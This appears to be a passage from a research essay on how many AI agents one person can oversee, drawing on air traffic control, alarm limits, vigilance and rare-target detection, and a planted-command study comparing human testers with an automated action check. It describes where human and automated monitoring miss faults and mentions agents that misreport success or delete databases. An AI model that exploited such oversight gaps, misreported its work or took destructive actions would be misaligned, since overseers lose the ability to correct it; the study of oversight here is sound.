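The fan-out formula might work reasonably well for AI agents that get stuck. If an agent stops with an error message after about 300 seconds and a developer needs 60 seconds to get it going again, the agent is much like the delivery robot. The numbers would still need correcting for queues, switching between agents, and the developer's trust in each one.

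Using the formula for oversight requires stronger assumptions, including that someone can tell when an agent's performance has fallen below the threshold. This was easy with Olsen and Wood's robots and the Coventry vehicles because they stopped moving. But an agent that has misunderstood a request may keep working quickly and report success. If it asks for help every five minutes but makes its first serious mistake after two, its neglect time for oversight is two minutes, not the five someone would estimate from a log of its questions.

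Interaction time would also have to include enough checking to find the mistakes. Suppose an agent works for 300 seconds and the developer glances at the result for 10. The formula gives 31 agents, but if a proper check takes 300 seconds, it gives 2. The figure of 31 is wrong if the glance misses serious faults, which can't be detected from the timing data.

The formula also assumes that the person can repair a problem after it occurs. It counts 70 seconds of unnoticed trouble as 70 seconds of lost work, which is reasonable for a robot stuck behind a tree. But if an agent deletes a database, the damage may be permanent before the developer can notice it. The relevant time is then how long the developer has to stop the action, which average neglect time doesn't measure.

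Agents would also need to be fairly independent. Two delivery robots on different streets can fail separately, but two agents editing the same program can break each other's work. The developer then has to check how their changes fit together as well as what each one did. Two agents make one pair, and ten make 45. Most pairs may not interact, but where they do, the developer needs more time per agent as the team grows.

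Finally, the formula can't return an answer below 1. As problems go unnoticed for longer, NT/(IT + WT) shrinks towards zero, but the formula still adds one machine. That makes sense if one person can always look after one robot by giving it their full attention. But a person who can't recognise an agent's faults may not be able to oversee even one.

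## Can the difficulty of supervised work be scored, and can limits be set from the score?

Fan-out treats all machines of one type as equally demanding, but the same machines can be much harder to supervise at some times than at others. Air traffic researchers have tried to score this difficulty from moment to moment, partly to decide how many aircraft one controller should handle. Limits are simpler in process plants, which count alarms, and in laboratories that screen cervical smears, which count slides.

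### Why counting aircraft was too crude

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides the airspace between airports into more than 750 sectors, each with a lead controller and sometimes an associate. Every sector has a Monitor Alert Parameter, a number of aircraft that triggers a warning when forecast traffic exceeds it. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP)*, describe the formula that the FAA used for many years. It assumes that each aircraft needs 36 seconds of the controller's time:

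aircraft limit = average time an aircraft spends in the sector / 36 seconds

Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the limit for a sector that aircraft take 6 minutes to cross is 10 aircraft. The maximum is 18, and control centres can adjust the calculated limit by up to 3, or by more if the local staff agree.

This is the fan-out formula in another form, with 36 seconds as the interaction time. It has the same flaw of leaving the operator no spare time. If the sector always held ten aircraft, a new one would arrive every 36 seconds and the controller would never have a break.

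A brief peak of ten aircraft would be easier to handle than a longer one, but the FAA's main measure of traffic is the highest number of aircraft in any one minute of a 15-minute period. Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke point out in *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management* that this measure ignores how long the peak lasts. It can also change when a few flights enter or leave slightly earlier, even if the controller has the same amount of work.

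Hanson and colleagues accept the logic of the formula but question using 36 seconds for every sector. They think the FAA chose a single figure because it had data on how long aircraft stay in each sector, but not on how long controllers spend on each aircraft. Where two streams of traffic merge, an aircraft might need 60 seconds of attention, which would reduce the limit from 10 to 6. The limit could be higher than 10 in a sector where every aircraft flies straight through at the same height.

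Even the average flight time depends on arbitrary choices. Hanson and colleagues analysed flights through 42 sectors around Miami and found some that had spent only a second in a sector. Leaving out flights that spent less than a minute in a sector raised the calculated limit by 1.0 aircraft on average, and by 3.3 in one sector. In another sector, using a single hour's flights instead of the 12-hour average could change the limit by nearly 7 aircraft.

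The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced a 1995 formula based on flight time with a model of controllers' workload. The notice explains that flight time doesn't reflect the complexity of a sector's traffic.

The new number is still a warning threshold, not a cap. The FAA's current rules, in *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, require traffic managers to analyse the expected load and recommend a response when there is a red alert. According to Hanson and colleagues, managers may accept the extra traffic for a short time, split the sector or add a controller. If that isn't enough, they can delay or reroute flights.

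### Building a score from the traffic

*Dynamic Density* (Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues, 1998) describes a score developed for NASA that combines the number of aircraft with the complexity of their movements. Five current and former air traffic controllers suggested what makes traffic difficult. The researchers kept eight features that a computer could calculate from radar data every two minutes, such as how many aircraft had turned, changed altitude or come close to another aircraft. Several features counted aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

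To test the score, observers sat behind controllers in Denver for a total of 24.5 hours and counted their actions, including radio calls and changes to the radar display. When every feature had a weight of 1, the score explained 55% of the variance in controllers' activity on average, compared with 33% for the aircraft count alone. But the score explained 90% of the variance in one session and 12% in another.

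Laudeman and colleagues then used half of the data to find better weights and the other half to test them. They dropped two features that added little, which left this formula:

dynamic density = 0.79 × aircraft in the sector
+ 2.17 × aircraft turning
+ 0.88 × aircraft changing altitude
+ 1.02 × aircraft within 5 nautical miles of another
+ 1.18 × aircraft 5 to 10 nautical miles from another
+ 1.85 × aircraft 25 to 70 nautical miles from one they may conflict with

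Ten aircraft flying straight and far apart score 7.9. If four of them are turning, two are changing altitude and two are 30 miles apart on course for a conflict, the score nearly triples to 22.0, although that doesn't mean the controller's job is three times as hard.

The new weights explained 50% of the variance in the test data, only slightly more than equal weights did (45%). Choosing the right features evidently mattered more than fine-tuning their weights.

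The researchers also asked 65 controllers in Oakland how much work each feature causes. The controllers rated conflicts between aircraft less than 25 miles apart highest, but this was one of the two features the researchers had dropped. Laudeman and colleagues suggest that such conflicts were too rare to affect the data much. This is a serious problem for scoring oversight in the same way, because the rarest situations may be the most dangerous. A score fitted to a developer's ordinary activity could give almost no weight to commands that delete a database.

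An activity count, like a log of clicks, leaves out thinking. Some of the features also result from the controller's own work. Aircraft near Denver often turned because a controller had told them to, so the score partly predicts radio calls from the turns those calls produced.

Other work doesn't show up in radar data. In bad weather, almost every pilot entering a sector asked how rough the air ahead was. These questions kept controllers busy on the radio but didn't change the score.

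### How much of the difficulty do the scores predict?

The FAA led a larger test that used people's ratings instead of their activity (Kopardekar and Magyarits, 2002, also titled *Dynamic Density*). 72 controllers and supervisors watched replays of traffic from four US control centres and rated its complexity from 1 to 7 every two minutes, producing over 6,400 ratings. The researchers compared four scores, including one that used Laudeman's features, and then combined the features of all four.

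The combined score had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings and explained 39% of their variance, compared with 0.48 and 23% for the aircraft count. The combined score's figures may be slightly too high because the researchers chose its weights using the same data.

On separate test data, 77% of the combined score's predictions were within one point of the rating. The average rating was 3.7, so someone who always guessed 4 would often be within one point too.

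The combined score was more useful for planning. With traffic forecasts made up to two hours ahead, a version of the score that accounted for how far ahead each forecast was made explained 40% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 17% for the forecast aircraft count.

The scores worked best in Denver and worst in Cleveland, which suggests they left out something that makes Cleveland's traffic difficult. Masalonis and colleagues analysed the same ratings and also found that different features mattered in different centres, but they thought the differences were small enough for the centres to share one set of features, at least in the near term.

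Fitting the weights to a particular place may not help much. *Investigating Sources of Mental Workload Using a High-Fidelity ATC Simulator* (Sanderson, Mooij and Neal, 2007) tested a score used by Australia's air traffic service on 21 professional controllers. The score explained 38% of the variance in their workload ratings. The best possible weights for the same features explained only 40%, so most of the remaining variance came from outside those features. When the controllers watched videos of their sessions and explained their ratings, they often mentioned traffic they expected to arrive as well as the aircraft they were already talking to.

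Weights from one country's airspace may also not be valid in another's. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) applies a simplified dynamic density score to airspace around Brest, France, but only to compare flight schedules, because the score's weights came from US airspace.

Researchers are still looking for better scores. *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (2026) describes dynamic density as widely used but limited, and suggests that measures based on pairs of aircraft may work better in some situations. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses machine learning to estimate controllers' task demand.

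A complexity score is also harder to act on than an aircraft count. If a sector has three aircraft too many, a manager can move three flights elsewhere, but Masalonis and colleagues point out that a complexity score that is too high doesn't by itself show what to change. They suggest displaying several measures separately so that managers can see the cause.

A score also doesn't determine the limit. *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (2025) explains that a sector's capacity, when measured with dynamic density, is the highest acceptable complexity. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable, either by finding the level of complexity at which errors become more common or by relying on experience.

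### Adding up the time that tasks take

A workload model measures difficulty more directly, by estimating how many seconds of work the traffic creates. *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (National Research Council, 2010) reviewed one such model, which the research organisation MITRE built for the FAA. The model simulates a sector's traffic and identifies the tasks that traffic requires, such as accepting an aircraft from the neighbouring sector or keeping two aircraft apart. It then adds up the time the lead controller needs for these tasks over 15 minutes.

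In an earlier version, a sector needed a second controller once the total passed 600 of the 900 seconds available. The model included only some of the work, and its developers assumed that the rest would fill the remaining 300 seconds, so they considered the lead controller fully occupied at 600 seconds. The limit's similarity to the 70% rule for drone operators is therefore misleading, even though 600 seconds is 67% of the available time.

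The developers tried several thresholds, including 550 and 580 seconds, and chose 600 because its results were closest to the staffing that managers thought appropriate. Managers were probably influenced by how they already staffed their sectors, so this is weak evidence that 600 seconds is the right limit.

The task times were also uncertain. MITRE estimated most of them by breaking tasks into syllables, key presses and glances. For example, a pilot's reply of 17 syllables took 2.6 seconds in the model and 3.2 seconds in an experiment. The developers had no field measurements of complete tasks, and the National Research Council concluded that nobody could tell whether the model's times were valid.

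The reviewers still considered the model a marked improvement on counting aircraft. They objected most strongly to a later version that used experts' opinions to account for the missing tasks, saying this added "little more than spurious precision". They wanted the FAA to measure controllers' work instead of repeatedly adjusting the model to match expert opinion.

### Why controllers' strategies make prediction difficult

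Sperandio (1971) showed that air traffic controllers spend less time on each aircraft when traffic rises, whereas adding up task times assumes a fixed pace. In *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, Sperandio (1978) argued that controllers avoid sudden overload by switching to less demanding methods and relaxing some of the standards they set for themselves.

Suppose a controller handles 20 aircraft in 15 minutes and normally spends 30 seconds on each, for a total of 600 seconds. If the number rises to 30 aircraft, a model with fixed task times predicts 900 seconds of work, which leaves no spare time. But a controller who cuts the time to 20 seconds per aircraft still needs only 600 seconds, so the model would overestimate the workload even though it correctly captures the increase in demand.

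Loft, Sanderson and colleagues (2007) reviewed this research in *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control*. They found that task demand was strongly related to workload, but that the relationship depended on how controllers set priorities and managed their own performance. They concluded that models won't predict workload well until the models include controllers' strategies.

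A steady workload therefore wouldn't show that the controller in the example could safely handle 30 aircraft. Safety would depend on what the controller had stopped doing to save those ten seconds. Dropping a courtesy to pilots would matter little, but without a second check for conflicts, the controller might miss one.

### Entropy as a measure of disorder

*A Systematic Literature Review on Complexity Safety Correlation Models* (2024) treats the complexity of air traffic as entropy, meaning disorder, and proposes that more disorder goes with more danger. It treats this disorder as an indirect measure of the controller's workload, not of the controller's capacity in bits.

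Air traffic can be more disordered yet easier to supervise. The entropy of the aircraft's headings is 3 bits if eight aircraft fly in different directions, and 1 bit if two fly in opposite directions. But the eight may be flying safely away from one another while the two are about to collide. A better measure could include positions and speeds, but it would also need to reflect which arrangements are dangerous.

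Xing and Manning (2005) found a similar problem when they reviewed complexity measures for controllers' displays. Some measures describe the information in the system and others describe the demands on the person looking at it. They concluded that neither kind gives a complete description for air traffic control.

### Alarm rates in process plants

Operators in refineries and chemical plants rely heavily on alarms to know when something needs attention. The best-known limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. In EEMUA 191, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 puts an acceptable load at about 150 alarms a day and the most an operator can manage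 at about 300.

These averages apply to normal operation. The greatest danger is often a flood of alarms after something goes wrong. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as starting when an operator receives ten or more alarms in ten minutes. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Britain's safety regulator later commissioned a survey of alarm systems, and the first edition of EEMUA 191 drew on it.

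That accident is good evidence that 275 alarms in 11 minutes is too many, but it can't show whether the everyday limit should be one alarm every ten minutes or one every five. The benchmarks rest mainly on industrial experience and judgement, not on measurements of how many alarms operators miss at each rate.

Alarm counts are crude in the same way as aircraft counts. Thirty alarms from one failed pump may need a single response, while two unrelated alarms may each need a difficult diagnosis. So the limits don't transfer directly to other work. One alarm every ten minutes would be 48 in an eight-hour day, which is fewer than the permission prompts many developers get. But a plant operator has to find out what is wrong and fix it, while a developer can answer many prompts after a quick check.

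### Slide limits for smear screening

Laboratory staff screen cervical smears by searching each slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. In 1988, after press reports about overworked screeners missing cancers, the US Congress required a limit on how many slides one person could examine. The federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, now sets the limit at 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50.

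The regulation treats 100 as an absolute maximum and not a target. A supervisor in each laboratory must set a personal limit for every screener based on the screener's performance, and review it at least every six months. These personal limits come closer to measuring oversight capacity than the aircraft or alarm limits do, because they depend on how well each person does the work. Laboratories can check performance by having someone re-examine the same slides.

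Slides have become harder to count because an imaging system can scan a slide and select a few areas for a person to look at. Under US rules for these systems, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected areas, as one if they examine the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if they do both. A screener who never needed to look beyond the selected areas could therefore review 200 slides in a day and still comply.

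Counting a slide as half assumes that it takes about half as much of the screener's capacity. Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues tested higher workloads with one of these systems and reported in 2010 that accuracy fell significantly when screeners examined more than 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such systems keep their average below 70 slides a day. Error data gave some support to the limit of 70, but the weight of one half was mainly a rule for counting work.

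### Why the limits don't convert into bits

The old aircraft formula allowed 36 seconds per aircraft, the stricter alarm benchmark allows ten minutes per alarm, and the smear regulation allows just under five minutes per slide. These times can't be compared directly because the jobs require different things, and measuring the work in bits doesn't make them comparable.

If 5% of smears are abnormal, the entropy of each result is 0.29 bits, so even a perfect screener who examined 100 slides in eight hours would supply only about 29 bits. That is 0.001 bits per second, a ten-thousandth of Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour. This rate doesn't show how many more slides the screener could examine, because most of the work is searching through thousands of cells, and the entropy of the result is the same however long the search takes.

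## Why do people miss rare faults even when they have time to look?

People miss things even when very little happens. Limits on aircraft, alarms and slides don't account for this because they assume that people miss things when they have too much to do. In experiments at Carnegie Mellon University that simulated surveillance with several cameras, people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared. If workload were the only cause, the people with 25 threats should have missed a larger share.

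Part of the explanation is that recognising a fault and being willing to report it are different things.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that signal detection theory treats a decision as a comparison between the evidence for a target and a threshold.

For a developer at a permission prompt, the evidence is how suspicious a command looks. Dangerous commands look more suspicious on average, but a clumsy harmless command can look worse than a tidy one that deletes a database. The developer stops every command that looks more suspicious than some threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the developer can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, regardless of where the criterion is.

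In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless commands and another, equally wide, for dangerous ones. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. Both quantities follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion c is 0 when the threshold is midway between the two curves and positive when the person is reluctant to raise an alarm.

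Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 sees 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. The table gives the average results for three criteria.

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 of 10 | 157 of 990 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 6.9 of 10 | 66 of 990 |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 5 of 10 | 23 of 990 |

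The reviewer is equally good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones in every row. With the strictest criterion, they miss half of the dangerous commands but interrupt the agent far less often.

Whether a strict criterion is a mistake depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a dangerous command were no worse than stopping a harmless one, the best criterion for this reviewer would be about 2.3, which catches only 10% of the dangerous commands. Someone who just tries to be right as often as possible treats the two errors as equally bad, and so will let most rare faults through. If a miss were 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless command, the best criterion would be 0.

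A hit rate alone can't show why people miss faults. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The rest may not have recognised the danger, or they may have needed a lot of evidence before refusing anything. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often the same testers refused harmless commands.

### What happens over a long watch

In 1943 the British Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate the job. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, then more slowly. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and psychologists now call this kind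 of decline the vigilance decrement.

Later studies found much the same curve, but mostly in group averages. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow it closely, so a supervisor can't use it to tell when a particular person needs a break.

Researchers also disagree about why people catch fewer faults over time. According to Buser, people in traditional vigilance tasks make fewer hits and more false alarms as the task goes on, which implies a loss of sensitivity. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which only a stricter criterion and lapses of attention reliably accounted for the decline. Either explanation could apply to Anthropic's testers, who also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. If they had lost sensitivity, telling them to be more suspicious would mostly produce more false alarms.

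### Boredom or effort?

One explanation for the vigilance decrement is that monotonous tasks bore people, so their attention drifts to their own thoughts. In support of this, people have done worse on some undemanding tasks than when they had two tasks at once, and they report more wandering thoughts as a session goes on. Making a task more varied or engaging can also improve performance.

The rival explanation is that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. This fits the finding that harder tasks and lack of sleep both make the decline worse. It also fits people's reports that such tasks are tiring and stressful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* says that early boredom theories, which blamed low arousal, couldn't explain these reports. Newer versions based on mind wandering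 explain them better.

Some researchers have tried to combine the two. In the resource-control account, people's mental resources stay constant, but their minds wander by default, and they gradually lose the control that keeps attention on the task. In another model, people weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing, often without being aware of it.

Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance fell over time when mental load was low or high, but not when it was intermediate. This seems to support a position between the boredom and effort explanations, though the result hasn't always replicated. Probably both boredom and effort matter, and their importance varies from job to job.

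### Does the decline happen in real jobs?

Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter makes people watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines. But they also cite a mammography study in which readers' sensitivity didn't fall over time, perhaps because missing a cancer matters much more than missing a jump of a clock hand.

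The tasks also differ. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments soon disappear, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays until someone answers it, so Mackworth's clock is a better model for watching an agent's log scroll past than for approving its commands one at a time.

Airports limit how long their staff can examine X-ray images of bags, but little evidence supports the limits. European rules require a break or a change of task after 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, could trace the 20-minute limit only to an airport security expert's belief that it came from vigilance research. US screeners had a 30-minute limit, and Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) wrote that its origin was unclear.

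Buser and colleagues tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while another 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The airport's software inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into X-ray images of real bags, which let the researchers measure the hit rate, the share of these threats that screeners caught. In the long sessions, the hit rate stayed stable when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, screeners sped up and their hit rate fell over time.

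An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At lower rates, their hit rate was stable.

These results suggest that people can inspect images at a moderate pace for longer than the rules allow. But Buser and colleagues let screeners stop when they felt tired, and the average long session lasted only 35 minutes, so the people still working after 50 minutes were probably those who felt fine. The screeners also saw an artificial threat about once every 45 images and got immediate feedback on each one, which may have kept them alert, so an overseer who goes weeks without seeing a fault might do worse.

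### Missing rare targets without a time limit

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that rarity makes people miss more targets, even when they can look for as long as they want. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments have found this prevalence effect with letters, medical images, baggage and road hazards.

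*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed.

A leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target. They may also give up searching sooner, in which case having more time doesn't help.

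People may also miss rare faults because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

A lapse of attention can be hard to distinguish from a strict criterion. Suppose the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 stops paying attention to 40% of the commands and approves all of those. Their hit rate falls from 84% to 50% and their false-alarm rate from 16% to 10%. Although their sensitivity and criterion haven't changed for the commands they pay attention to, the formulas would give a sensitivity of 1.3 and a criterion of 0.65, as if they had become less able to detect faults and more reluctant to raise an alarm.

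The laboratory results may exaggerate the prevalence effect in real work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they were right, which few real jobs allow. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. A developer gets some feedback like this, because most approved commands cause no visible harm. Small studies also reported larger shifts than big ones, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished.

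Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, but particular kinds of fault can be far rarer. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, but an overseer would have the same problem with an unusual kind of fault.

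The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having two people search together. Only giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly made people more willing to report a target. The failure with pairs suggests that a second reviewer may not catch what the first one missed, because rarity can make both of them reluctant to raise an alarm.

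### Tests with radiologists and airport screeners

Professionals might be less affected than volunteers, because they have more practice and a stronger reason to be careful. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) is the best test of this in a real workplace. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the share was 50%.

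The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory, so those seven were clearly visible to someone who expected to find cancer.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. But people may concentrate harder during a three-hour test than on an ordinary working day.

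A change of criterion alone doesn't seem to explain the errors either. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If only their criterion had changed, the simple model predicts that the clinic figure would have been about 10%. They may have been somewhat worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

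An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to how well radiologists ranked diseased cases above healthy ones. But this measure doesn't depend on the radiologists' criterion, so it couldn't have detected a shift in it. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that prevalence had changed the radiologists' confidence ratings in a way that fits such a shift. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

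*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is harder to reconcile with the others, because even novices didn't miss more lesions when lesions were rare. The paper suggests that the task may have been too easy. If dangerous cases look very different from harmless ones, a reader can require much stronger evidence before reporting a case as dangerous and still catch nearly all of them.

Airport screeners do seem to be affected by how rare threats are. Buser describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners examined images for an hour, once with threats in 50% of the bags and once with threats in 12.5%. When threats were rarer, their hit rate and false-alarm rate were both lower. The researchers had told them how common threats would be, but the difference in false alarms still grew over roughly the first 20 minutes, as if the screeners had to experience the rarity for themselves.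 Breaks made no difference to detection, though screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

This experiment also exposed a problem with d′. According to the standard formula, the screeners became better at detecting threats when threats were rarer, even though they were also working faster. Buser finds this implausible and concludes that the two bell curves aren't equally wide. With a measure that allows for different widths, the change looks like a shift in criterion. So a company trying to learn why its reviewers miss faults would have to check the widths of the curves as well as count errors.

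Screeners can also become less strict. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which screeners searched several sets of images, only one of which had many banned objects. They detected them better in that set, and the improvement lasted into the next one, when banned objects were rare again.

### The cost of motivating careful checks

Rare faults also give people less reason to look carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon modelled a company that pays someone to check an AI system's work but can't observe how hard that person tries. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that the company has to pay more to keep the person checking as the system becomes more reliable.

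Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the argument. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes an effort e corrects an error with probability q(e). The probability that the final result is right is:

1 − p(1 − q(e))

When p is small, pay based on accuracy can barely distinguish a reviewer who corrects nothing from a perfect one.

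Say a thorough check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and always finds the error. The company pays a bonus for every correct result. Checking raises the chance of getting the bonus by p, so the bonus must be at least $1/p to make the effort worthwhile:

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct result |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

If each error costs the company $500 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check is worth $5 to the company and costs the reviewer only $1. Both could gain from it. But the company won't pay $100 per result for a check worth $5, so the check doesn't happen.

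Yin and colleagues prove that no payment scheme based only on accuracy solves the problem. A better scheme can make the necessary pay rise more slowly than 1/p, but it still rises without limit as p approaches zero. They propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects, so the reward for checking doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate.

According to Wharton, a company could also delay using the better AI, stop checking and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Checking also takes less effort if people can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, because they can focus on those cases.

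These results assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. But a developer protecting their own database has a personal reason to check, and many professionals take pride in being careful. The model also excludes fines, which could create the same incentive more cheaply but might make the job hard to fill.

There is some evidence that people respond to reliability in roughly this way. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. This can be reasonable, because a check is worth less when the AI is probably right, but it becomes a problem if the AI is confidently wrong about something important.

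Incentives probably can't explain all the misses, however. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in a laboratory test, even though they had more reason to be careful there, because they believed the patients were real.

### Why items per hour can't define capacity

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 checks 30 commands an hour and treats missing a dangerous command as 20 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If 5% of the commands are dangerous, a reviewer using the best criterion catches about 85% of them. If the company then switches to a better agent and only 0.5% are dangerous, a reviewer using the best criterion catches about 44%, even though the reviewer's pace, ability and priorities haven't changed.

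If the company requires a hit rate of 80%, 30 commands an hour is within the reviewer's capacity with the old agent but beyond it with the new one. Cutting the rate to 15 an hour would help only if the reviewer used the extra time to better distinguish faulty commands from sound ones, or if the slower pace led them to adopt a looser criterion. The new agent would still be safer overall, since the reviewer would miss about 3 faults in every 1,000 commands, compared with about 8 with the old one.

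Items per hour therefore can't define oversight capacity alone. A measure of capacity also has to include how common faults are, the false-alarm rate the organisation will tolerate, and the length of the session.

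## What happens when people supervise AI agents?

Measuring a hit rate requires knowing which items were faulty. This is difficult when AI agents do ordinary work, because a developer may approve a bad command and see no harm from it for weeks. Researchers can solve the problem by planting faults. Company records cover far more people than these experiments, but they mostly show what reviewers did, not whether the reviewers were right.

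### Planting a dangerous command

In the largest test of this kind, 143 of Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. An outside research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study and recorded their answers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Each tester saw one planted command, and approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

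Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only 6 of those it allowed. The other two numbers in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
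|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too, and the testers were a poor backup for it.

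The check's rate stayed flat through a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so part of the decline may come from a change in which testers were answering.

With so many testers, the average of 13.6% is fairly precise (within about 2 percentage points either way). We can infer much less about any one tester, because each saw only one planted command. Perhaps one tester in seven was careful and would have caught nearly all such commands, or perhaps every tester had a one-in-seven chance of catching one. A company could address the problem by choosing its reviewers well, but only in the first case.

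We can't work out the testers' sensitivity (d′) without their false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless commands they refused. Their sensitivity was about 1.5 if that rate was 0.5%, about 0.8 if it was 3%, and zero if they refused harmless commands as often as dangerous ones.

The comparison with the automatic check was also uneven. Anthropic built the check to find dangerous commands and gave it more than twenty default rules about what to block, whereas nobody told the testers what to look for. Reviewers who had a similar list and cared about the project might catch many more dangerous commands.

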